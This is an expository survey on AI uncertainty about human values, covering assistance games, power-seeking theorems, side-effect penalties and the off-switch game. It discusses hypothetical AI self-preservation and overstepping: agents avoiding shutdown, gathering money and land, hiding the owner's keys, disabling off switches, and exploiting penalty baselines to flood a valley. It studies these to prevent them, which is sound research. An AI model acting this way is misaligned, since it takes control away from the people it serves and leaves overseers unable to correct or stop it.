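The AI can consider each possibility separately. Suppose Friendliness is either X or Y. If it is X and the AI asks the programmers, they will probably say so, and the AI has a 90% chance of choosing X. If it doesn't ask, it has a 50% chance. The same figures hold if Friendliness is Y, so asking raises the AI's chance of choosing correctly by 40 percentage points, however likely it thinks X is.

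The AI can also choose a subgoal without listing candidates for its terminal value. It might have learned that asking the programmers is a good way to find out about Friendliness, and that this works about equally well whatever the answer is. It can then conclude that it should ask.

Yudkowsky notes that branching is more cumbersome but takes less intelligence, because the AI only has to work through specific cases. Branching also gives an exact figure for the benefit of asking, which can be weighed against the drawbacks. The general argument is harder to quantify, but it still applies when the AI's list of cases is incomplete. If an owner wants the land kept as her father left it, an AI that considers only harvest and wildlife has no branch for that wish, but one that reasons generally can still expect her to mention it.

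### Assistance games

So far the owner has only answered questions. But she wants the land managed well too, so she has a reason to help the AI understand her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a game between a human, H, and a robot, R. Most researchers now call it an assistance game. It has these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world;
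- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and the robot;
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of the next state, given the present state and both actions;
- Θ, a set of reward parameters θ, each standing for one thing the human might want;
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward for a state and a pair of actions if θ is what she wants;
- P_0(s_0, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and θ;
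- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and θ. Only the human sees θ. At each step, the human and the robot both see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, r_t = R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ). The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected value of Σ_t γ^t r_t.

The robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, not the robot's estimate of it, so the game has the external reference that Yudkowsky wanted. The game also avoids the mistake of simply copying people's desires. A robot that learns from watching someone in the morning that she wants coffee should want her to get what she wants, rather than want coffee itself.

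In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human wants some balance of paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Then a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

The robot should wait for her to act first. If it went first, it would treat θ as 0.5 and make 50 of each, worth 50. Suppose instead it waits and sees her make two paperclips. If she makes whatever she likes best, θ must be above 0.5, and it is 0.75 on average. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, worth 67.5 on average, which is 17.5 more than if it had gone first.

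Asking her a question would help the robot a lot before she has moved and very little afterwards. If the robot could learn θ exactly, it could expect about 67.8. That is 17.8 more than it can expect at the start, but only 0.3 more than it can expect after watching her. A robot that has watched carefully should therefore interrupt her only if the interruption would do almost no harm.

The human has a reason to teach the robot her preferences. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. If she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will conclude that she likes both equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. The paper shows that she should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly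 0.45 to 0.55. However, her teaching raises the average total over all values of θ only from 69 to about 69.3, because θ seldom falls in that range.

The robot waits and the human teaches only because both players share a reward that the robot can't see. The game's rules don't reward waiting or teaching directly.

In a second test, a simulated human steered a robot around a map to show it which places she valued. The robot learned her values much better when she visited both of the good places than when she went straight to the best one and stayed there, which taught it little else. Across 500 random reward functions, demonstrations meant to teach did better on every measure. Real people may not teach so well. The optimal strategies assume that the human and the robot can agree on a plan in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality.

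*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies a class of games in which the human can teach the robot her goal without losing any reward, because every goal can be reached by an action that also reveals it. For example, if two paths to the kitchen are equally short, she can take the one that she would not take to the garden. The robot has to understand that she chose the path partly to tell it something. When one action is equally good for several goals, it reveals only part of what she wants, and the paper leaves that case to later work.

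### A stated goal as evidence

People usually tell a machine what they want by writing down a goal, and that goal can be evidence too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) developed this idea in *Inverse Reward Design*. Their robot assumes that the designer chose the stated reward because it led to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind. If w is the true reward, w̃ the stated one and M̃ the environment she was thinking of, the robot's belief is:

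P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M̃) · P(w)

The first factor on the right is high when following w̃ in M̃ would have produced behavior that scores well under the true reward w. The second is the robot's prior. If something never appears in M̃, its value under w doesn't affect how well w̃ works there, so the stated reward gives no evidence about that value.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested this in a simulated world called Lavaland. The designer wanted a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass, and she didn't consider lava when she wrote the reward. On a new map with lava, a robot that took the reward literally would cross the lava whenever that was shorter. The inverse-reward-design robot was unsure whether lava was good, bad or neutral, and went around it.

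Uncertainty alone would not have made the Lavaland robot avoid the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown a year earlier that once a robot can learn nothing more about the reward, its best policy is to maximize the average reward under its beliefs. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average reward is zero, and the robot should walk straight across. The Lavaland robot went around because it gave extra weight to the worst of the rewards it thought possible. A robot that plans this way will also avoid new things that are good, such as a field of gold, unless it can ask about them.

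### A building assistant in Minecraft

Most early assistance games had ten or fewer possible goals, and the players collected things like lemons or gemstones. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, following a plan that the assistant can't see. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 places, each of which holds either air or one of nine types of block. Both players gain 1 point for every correct change and lose 1 for every wrong one.

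The assistant has a neural network that predicts which block the person wants in each place and what the person will do next. It uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained assistants with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that has no separate goal predictor. In tests with a simulated human, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house. The researchers think PPO did poorly because it had to learn to guess the goal and to act on the guess at the same time, from very noisy rewards. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the simulated human's actions from 200 to 158.

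They then compared it with assistants that learned by imitation, using a more realistic simulated human:

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Human's actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Trained to predict what a builder does next | 2.3% | 240 |
| The same, then trained to copy an expert human assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Sixteen people also built houses with and without help. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert and 4.0 for a human expert.

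The assistant waited and learned much as the theory predicts. It watched a player outline the foundation of a house and then dug it out. Later, it built some walls too high, and after the player broke one block, it removed the rest of the excess blocks.

These results cover a narrow kind of help. The players couldn't talk, so the assistant could watch them but not ask them questions. Every player had an exact, fixed plan, and the program could check each block against it. Laidlaw and colleagues also made no full comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots on people's ratings, because they found the method hard to apply to a game with two active players.

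The experiment does bear on an older objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports Yudkowsky's argument that nobody knew how to make systems trained by gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern AI, uncertain about their goals. Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of assistance games, replied that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable parts, and he pointed to AlphaZero's old-fashioned search as an example. AssistanceZero is a system of that kind. But Yudkowsky had also said that people could only aim such systems at goals in an environment the programmers fully understood, and the experiment's grid of blocks is such an environment.

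### Language models that ask

Unlike the Minecraft assistant, a chatbot can ask the user questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted the assistance game to conversation with a method called REVOIR, which uses a language model to propose several guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question under each guess and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks the question only if the expected result, after accounting for the burden on the user, is better than that of acting immediately.

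In simulated household tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk", REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when given examples of other users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. With the examples, REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked by about 6 percentage points. Without them, it satisfied about half the preferences, roughly the same as that assistant, but asked an eleventh as many questions.

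A variant of REVOIR chose questions by how much they would reduce its uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions it did about as well as the original, but with one model it asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions. An answer can greatly reduce the AI's uncertainty without changing what it should do. For example, if every species on the land needs the same habitat, the AI has no reason to ask the owner which one she likes best.

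In another test, users could correct a wrong answer, and REVOIR asked fewer questions because it could also learn from the corrections. This works when a mistake is easy to undo, as a wrong answer in a chat often is. The land AI couldn't rely on corrections, because the owner can't put the scrub back.

Ordinary language models seem to ask too few clarifying questions. One model asked for very few clarifications when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let it reason for longer before replying. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models settled on a task after one to three turns and learned almost nothing from the conversation, while models from the Qwen3.5 family took six to eight turns and learned more. The largest Qwen model was better than a small one at picking out the right task, but it was also more often confident and wrong (17.9% versus 4.8% on one set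 of tasks).

This kind of overconfidence makes the calculation unreliable. Suppose the land AI is 99.5% sure of harvest when the evidence supports only 90%. Its confidence is above the 99.1% threshold, so it will clear the scrub without asking, and the true expected value is again −1.

Training can improve the questions an AI asks. M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details, and trained a small model to recover them by questioning a simulated user. When the model could ask one question for each hidden detail, it recovered 78.2% of them, up from 27.7% before training. When it couldn't ask anything, training made no real difference, so the model had learned to ask better questions and not just to guess better. In a study with 76 people, the trained model helped them match a picture more closely with fewer questions.

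The model was worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. When it could end the conversation itself, it usually asked too few, and it recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. In training, either the number of questions was fixed or the user ended the conversation, so the model never had to decide when to stop.

### Too many values to compute

All of these calculations average over possible terminal values, and there may be far too many to list. Planning several steps ahead makes the calculations harder still, because the agent has to consider what it might learn at each step and what it would do next in each case.

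Assistance games are easier than most games with hidden information because the only hidden information is θ, which the human knows and the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a single planner can solve the game for both players, keeping track only of the state and the robot's belief about θ. But the planner has to choose a human action for every possible θ. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, it must compare 3^10, or 59,049, plans for the human's next move alone. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. Their method also works for humans who aren't perfectly rational.

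Larger problems need approximations. AssistanceZero predicts the block in each of 1,100 places, which takes 11,000 probabilities, instead of listing 10^400 possible houses. In its question-answering tests, REVOIR used five guesses about the user's meaning and looked only one question ahead.

These shortcuts can make an agent undervalue questions. If the same action is best under all five guesses, no simulated answer will change the agent's choice, so it will conclude that asking is worthless. Looking one step ahead causes a similar problem when two questions are useful only together. Suppose the land AI should spare the scrub only if the owner loves birds *and* rare birds nest there. If neither answer alone would change its decision, it will ask neither question.

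The objection rules out exact solutions to most real problems, but rough solutions can still be useful. In Minecraft, an assistant with an approximate belief about the goal was much more useful than one trained by imitation. The danger is that an agent using a poor approximation will usually mistake it for certainty about the goal.

### Comparing one value's scale with another's

More computing power wouldn't help with the other objection, which is that the owner's preferences don't fix the exchange rate between the harvest and wildlife columns. Multiplying the wildlife column by different amounts changes which option is best:

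| Wildlife column multiplied by | Clear | Mix | Restore | Ask | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.9 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 8.1 | Clear |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 0.8 | 8.8 | Ask |
| 100 | −991 | 43.6 | 80 | 78.1 | Restore |

In the last row, the AI restores the habitat without asking, although it is 90% sure that the owner wants a harvest. A value with large enough numbers can determine the decision even if the AI thinks that value is improbable. More evidence can change the AI's credences without changing the scale of those numbers.

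One remedy is to rescale each column so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. With the original four options, this makes asking worth about 0.91 and clearing 0.90, so the AI should ask, but only by a narrow margin. However, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the AI could also poison the land, which scores 0 for harvest and −1,000 for wildlife. This widens the range of wildlife scores so much that rescaling shrinks the difference between clearing and restoring to almost nothing, and the AI clears the scrub without asking.

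Another remedy is to find something that matters equally under both values. For example, the AI could measure both columns in hours of the owner's time. It could ask how many hours she would give up to save a harvest if she cared about harvest, and how many to save the scrub if she cared about wildlife. This works only if an hour is worth the same to her in both cases, and her preferences within each column can't establish that either.

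The experiments avoid the problem by choosing a scale in advance. In the Minecraft test, every block counts for 1, whichever house the player has in mind. The household test measures the share of preferences satisfied, so "use non-dairy milk" gets the same weight as "serve beverages first", even for someone with a milk allergy.

Asking makes an agent less dependent on the exchange rate, because the agent needs only one column once the owner has answered. In the land example, asking is the best option whenever the multiplier is between about 0.084 and 81, a range of nearly a thousandfold. A designer who can't fix the exchange rate exactly may still be able to say that it lies within that range.

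## Can subgoals that serve almost any value stand in for the unknown one?

The AI that manages land can't always ask the landowner what she wants. She may be ill or undecided, or want something that isn't on the AI's list. The AI could then choose subgoals that would serve almost any value. If it leaves the scrub standing and keeps the soil healthy, she can still have a harvest, a nature reserve or the land as her father left it, even if the AI never considered that last wish.

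### What most values need

A convergent subgoal is one that is useful for most terminal values. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists survival, resources, information, greater intelligence and keeping one's options open. Tarsney suggests that many if not all of these are forms of power.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this idea a formal theory. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward. They define the power of a state s as:

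POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E_R[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*_R(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards if its reward function is R and γ discounts later rewards. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent receives it whatever it does next. E_R averages over possible reward functions, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A state the agent can't leave has a POWER of 1/2. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average value of the higher of two random draws.

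The main proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left to one room or right to any of three, and must stay for good in the room it picks. If a reward function makes the left room best, swapping that room's reward with the reward of a room on the right makes the right path best. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, and some that favour right have no partner. If the four rewards all differ, the highest is on the right in three quarters of the ways to assign them to the rooms.

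A shut-down agent is like an agent in the single room, because it can't reach anything else. Turner and colleagues prove that for agents that maximize long-run average reward, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most scoring rules favour avoiding the ghosts, even rules quite unlike the real one.

The theorems concern an onlooker who doesn't know the agent's reward function, but similar arithmetic applies to an agent that doesn't know its own true value and expects to learn it. If the land AI will know what the owner values before it has to choose, the uncleared land is worth 9.8, the same as if she answered its question for free. Once the AI has cleared the scrub, the land is worth −1. Like POWER, the 9.8 is an average of the best results under each value. Uncertainty about its value can therefore give an agent *more* reason to gather power, since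 with money and many options it could serve whichever value turned out to be right.

### How far the results reach

"Most reward functions" here means most of the shuffled versions of any given one, each counted equally. Designers don't pick reward functions by shuffling. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one, but add that finding one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard. The proofs also cover only optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and trained systems are rarely optimal.

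An action can lead to more power than the alternative and still be the best choice for only a minority of goals. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes an environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The same numbers arise if a traveller can reach three towns from a crossroads, and two of those towns also have a direct road from the traveller's door. The crossroads offers more choice, but it is a detour for anyone who prefers one of those two towns.

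Tarsney drops the special assumptions about rewards. His agent maximizes expected utility over a finite set of outcomes, and he measures its power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes it can bring about. If one position offers everything a second does and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

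Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that in such cases no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome it chooses, which leaves the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest 1 should prefer the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0 should prefer the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 instead of 1/3, so neither position is more powerful for both agents.

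Predictions based on convergence are firmer when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost certainly. An agent with nearly any goal would prefer to have that power, unless reaching it has very serious downsides or the agent already expects to do very well. Tarsney thinks convergence may predict little in a world of many rivals, where even the strongest can't expect to come close to such power.

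A subgoal can also be useful to an agent that would never pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that showing AI systems would disempower humanity requires showing that they would pursue power to that degree. He finds that neither Turner and colleagues' theorem nor the leading informal arguments show this.

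This is an objection to what others have proved, and it leaves open how a badly designed agent would behave. Tarsney adds that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than a taste for it. But the land AI's designers know something about its preferences. If they make sure that taking the farm from its owner is a grave loss under nearly every candidate value, it will also be a grave loss under the AI's average over those values.

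### Whose options?

An AI managing land for its owner might keep its own options open by buying the neighbouring farms, putting the money in an account that only it could use, and making itself hard to switch off. These steps would help it serve the owner if it later learned what she valued. But if it learned wrongly, it would use its new power to pursue the wrong values. Options that the owner controls are safer in this respect, because she will use them according to her own values, whether or not the AI has understood them.

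The AI can sometimes gain power without taking any from her. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. But when people want different things and won't give way, one person's power to get an outcome depends at least partly on others being unable to prevent it.

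Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the future tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but they say nobody yet has a formal account of when seeking power means disempowering others. They cite earlier experiments on *empowerment*, roughly how much someone's actions can influence what happens to them next. In those experiments, artificial agents behaved like adversaries when they minimized a human player's empowerment and were helpful when they maximized it.

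### Penalizing changes in what the agent could do

One way to build this kind of caution into an agent is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced. The designer accepts that the stated reward R may be wrong and adds a penalty for changing how well the agent could pursue other, auxiliary goals:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a_0)|

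Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could score on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. The baseline action a_0 is usually to do nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Many versions also divide the sum by the size of the baseline scores. Because of the absolute value, the penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so an AI that bought up the neighbouring farms would also incur a penalty.

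Suppose a robot works on a grid two squares high and four wide. The bottom row contains, from left to right, a shed, the robot, a seedling and a gate, and the top row is empty. The robot earns 1 for reaching the gate, and each move of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. It can reach the gate in two moves by trampling the seedling or in four by going round it. The auxiliary goals are to water the seedling, which the robot can do from any square beside it, and to reach the shed.

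If the robot waits for one move, it can water the seedling on the next, so that goal is worth 0.9. If it steps on the seedling, the goal is worth 0, a change of 0.9. If it steps up into the top row, it needs one more move before it can water, so the goal is worth 0.81, a change of only 0.09. These are the totals for each route, with later steps discounted:

| | Over the seedling | Round it | Stand still |
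|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reaching the gate | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Changes in ability to water the seedling | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Changes in ability to reach the shed | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Score if λ = 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Score if λ = 1 | −0.16 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Score if λ = 1.5 | −0.69 | −0.15 | 0 |

The robot goes around the seedling only if λ is between about 0.36 and 1.25. If λ is smaller, the robot tramples the seedling, and if λ is larger, it never leaves its square.

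The example is somewhat contrived because one of the auxiliary goals involves the seedling. If the only auxiliary goal involved the shed, trampling would carry the smaller penalty, and the robot would trample the seedling at any λ that let it move at all.

Experiments with auxiliary goals have been somewhat encouraging, even though finding goals that cover everything important looks hopeless in a large world. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced test worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules, and noted that methods like AUP needed more research before they could handle such worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single, randomly generated auxiliary reward. The agent completed its tasks with modest overhead and avoided many side effects, which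 they call rather surprising. A random reward may work because it depends a little on many things in the scene, including some the designer forgot.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses how to choose λ. It replaces the Q-values with scoring functions of any kind and adjusts λ while the agent works, using conformal methods, which draw on past errors to control the rate of future ones. The resulting guarantee covers how often undesirable outcomes happen in the long run. That suits an agent that makes many small decisions, but it is less reassuring for the land AI, which can clear the scrub only once.

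### Rewarding the agent for future tasks

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues turned the penalty into a bonus in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). Their agent earns extra reward for keeping itself able to do whatever someone might ask of it next. *Be Considerate* (2021) restates the simplest version, in which each step to a new state s′ adds:

β(1 − γ) · Σ_i F(i) · V_i*(s′)

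Each possible task i is to reach a certain goal state. F(i) is the probability of that task, V_i*(s′) is how well the agent could do it starting from s′, and β sets how much future tasks matter. When the current task ends, the agent gets the bonus without the factor 1 − γ. An agent that stayed in s′ forever would earn the same total, because (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 1.

Suppose next season's task is equally likely to be growing crops or sheltering birds. If the AI clears the scrub now, it can grow crops perfectly (a score of 1) but can't shelter birds (0), so its average ability is 0.5. If it leaves the scrub, it can either shelter birds at once (1) or clear the scrub and sow a little late (say, 0.9), so its average ability is 0.95.

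This simple version can give the AI a reason to interfere with its owner. If she starts to clear the scrub herself, the AI's average will fall from 0.95 to 0.5 unless it stops her, so it has a reason to hide her tractor keys. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. They remove it with a baseline, counting only the tasks that would still be possible if the AI had done nothing. Once the owner has decided to clear the scrub, the bird task would be lost anyway, so the AI gains nothing by stopping her. They left worlds with random events to later work, along with the question of whether the method creates other bad incentives. They also suggested learning F from human feedback, since somebody has to decide which tasks might come next.

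Both methods use the agent's own abilities as a stand-in for other people's. This often works, because damage such as a trampled seedling reduces everyone's options. But suppose the land AI puts a fence round the farm and keeps the only key. Its own ability to grow crops or shelter birds hardly changes, so both methods do little to discourage the fence, even though the owner can no longer get in. *Be Considerate* notes that the future-tasks bonus depends on the agent's own ability, and it proposes rewarding an agent for what *others* can expect to achieve. The agent then needs to know what others can do and roughly what they might want.

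### A kitchen full of means

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) suggest in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* that this consideration for others could come from the structure of goals, without a separate penalty. Their argument has five steps.

1. A terminal goal carries no concern for anything else. Someone who cares only about baking one chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done.
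2. A subgoal does carry such a concern. If the baker has to fetch cocoa powder, smashing the eggs on the way out would be a mistake, because the cake needs eggs too. Fetching cocoa therefore comes with an unstated demand not to make the other subgoals much harder.
3. The demand broadens when the agent doesn't know which subgoals are coming or who will pursue them. A chef who cares only about a restaurant's success can't foresee tomorrow's orders, so he avoids wasting anything that any dish might need. And because other chefs work there too, he puts the eggs back where they will look for them.
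4. Most jobs in a kitchen need the same few things, such as clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who kept these available would stay out of the way of almost everybody's subgoals, whatever those people finally wanted.
5. A mind might therefore do without a terminal goal. All its goals, even the highest, would be of the considerate kind.

They hope such a mind would be *corrigible*, meaning roughly that it would let people correct it and not get in their way. In step 4, convergent subgoals also become helpful instead of threatening. A chef who bakes this cake for the restaurant's sake leaves the plates for his colleagues, whereas he would grab them if he cared only about the cake.

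Wentworth and Lorell themselves raise a doubt about step 4. The considerate chef might be willing to ruin a taxi driver in another city, who plays no part in the restaurant's success. The argument protects the driver only if nearly everyone's goals need some of the same things across the whole world, as well as within one kitchen, and if those things are important enough. They also say that nobody has yet worked out the unstated demands mathematically. They suggest studying how optimization problems break into parts, and training systems to work alongside copies of themselves.

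Several commenters on the post questioned the kitchen example. They objected that the chefs all work for the same restaurant, and that any agents who knew they shared a final goal would want to be predictable to one another. One commenter expected that an AI with only convergent subgoals would fill the universe with batteries, computers and robots, and asked why it would respect anyone else's goals. Wentworth replied that it would build such things only where they didn't obstruct other plans, and would leave them easy for others to use.

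Other commenters had more practical worries. A restaurant sometimes has to close for renovation, which is worth doing even though it blocks every chef's work for a while. Police and soldiers obstruct other people's plans on purpose. An AI that treated every demand as a hard limit might be unable to do anything, and one much stronger than everyone else might no longer need their cooperation. Another commenter remarked that a kitchen's rules do little for creatures that aren't part of the team, such as cockroaches.

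Step 5 seems the weakest, because a mind with no terminal value has nothing to give its subgoals worth. The unstated demands cover how to bake the cake without annoying anyone, but they give the chef no reason to bake it. If customers supply the orders, the chef doesn't need a terminal value of his own, but then he is serving theirs.

*Simplifying Corrigibility* also argues that an AI that wanted roughly what we want would try to acquire almost all the properties people mean by corrigibility, provided that the AI didn't resist modification. But the paper concedes that this willingness to be modified is unnatural for goal-directed agents and won't arise without special effort.

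### Compared with what?

A penalty for changing things needs a baseline. Suppose the land AI's baseline is the land as it was on the day the AI started work. Every change then counts against the AI, including the owner's, so it has a reason to interfere with her.

Suppose instead that the AI compares the land with how it would be if the AI had never acted. If it puts out a fire in the scrub, the surviving scrub adds to its penalty, because without the AI the scrub would have burned. The AI can then reduce the penalty by burning the scrub down.

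AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the fire is out, doing nothing leaves the scrub alone. But this baseline handles slow disasters badly. If the AI opens a sluice that will flood the valley in an hour, the penalty is small because it could still close the sluice on the next move. It then does nothing for an hour, which carries no penalty by definition, and the valley floods.

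### Options that compete

Even with a good baseline, the AI can't keep every option open. Suppose the stream on the land feeds a marsh. If the AI dams the stream, the marsh will dry out, but if it doesn't, floods will wash away the soil that crops need. Doing nothing therefore favors the wildlife over the harvest. In AUP, the decision depends on which auxiliary goals are used; in the future-tasks method, on F; and for Wentworth and Lorell's chef, on what he counts as most people's needs. Choosing any of these is partly a guess about what the owner values, and the AI was trying to do without such guesses.

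An option is also worth keeping only if somebody may use it. Suppose the land AI can leave the land alone for a year, which earns nothing and makes every later result worth 10% less. With probability q, the owner will say during that year what she values. If she does, the AI can expect a result worth 9.8 before the 10% reduction. If she doesn't, it plants the mixture, which is worth 4 before the reduction. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × (9.8q + 4(1 − q)), which is more than planting the mixture now if q is above about 7.7%. If she will never say, each year of waiting reduces the mixture's value by a tenth, so the AI should plant it now.

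## Does uncertainty about its values make an agent accept correction?

So far the land AI has decided when to ask its owner a question, but she may also want to stop it when it hasn't asked. If she reaches for its off switch while it is starting the tractor, an AI with a fixed goal of clearing the scrub has a reason to prevent her from pressing it, because it can't clear anything once it is off. An AI that is unsure what she values might let her press the switch, since she may know that clearing the scrub is a mistake.

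### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, built a small model of this situation. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling the off switch, which is worth U;
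- announce the action and wait, so that she can either allow it (worth U) or switch the robot off (worth 0);
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

As in other assistance games, the robot's payoff is the person's utility. If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting is worth U or 0, whichever is higher, so the robot can expect E[max(U, 0)]. If it doesn't wait, it must either act or switch itself off without learning anything from her, and the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0).

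Waiting can never be worse, because max(U, 0) is at least as high as both U and 0 for every value of U. Its average is therefore at least as high as both 0 and the average of U. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Waiting is worth 4 more because there is a 40% chance that the person will save the robot from a loss of 10.

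The robot learns from her decision whether U is above or below zero, so this is the same reasoning that shows free information can't lower an agent's expected utility. The robot accepts being switched off only because her decision depends on U. If lightning switched it off at random 40% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 it expects from acting, and the robot would have a reason to protect itself from lightning.

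### How good does the person's judgment have to be?

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Acting is still worth 2, so the robot waits as long as e is below 0.4. It defers to a person who is often wrong because it has a 40% chance of being wrong itself.

If the robot becomes 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e. It now waits only if e is below 0.01. When a bad action loses as much as a good one gains, the robot defers only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is. The robot tolerates more error when a bad action would lose more. If the loss were 100 instead of 10, a robot that is 99% sure would still wait for someone who errs up to about 9.2% of the time.

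A robot that is completely certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting for the approval of someone who never errs, and it loses by waiting for anyone else. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the robot estimates the person's utilities from the preferences she communicates. When her rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utilities.

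Sometimes the robot should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it is supposed to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

Their model of human error also allows people to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows an action worth U with this probability, where β measures how noisy her decisions are:

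π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Someone who is wrong 1% of the time when 10 is at stake would be wrong about 9% of the time when 5 is at stake, but only about 0.01% of the time when 20 is. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², waiting instead of taking its next best option gains it:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly the person's decision responds to U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The first term makes up for that loss, but it shrinks as the robot becomes more certain.

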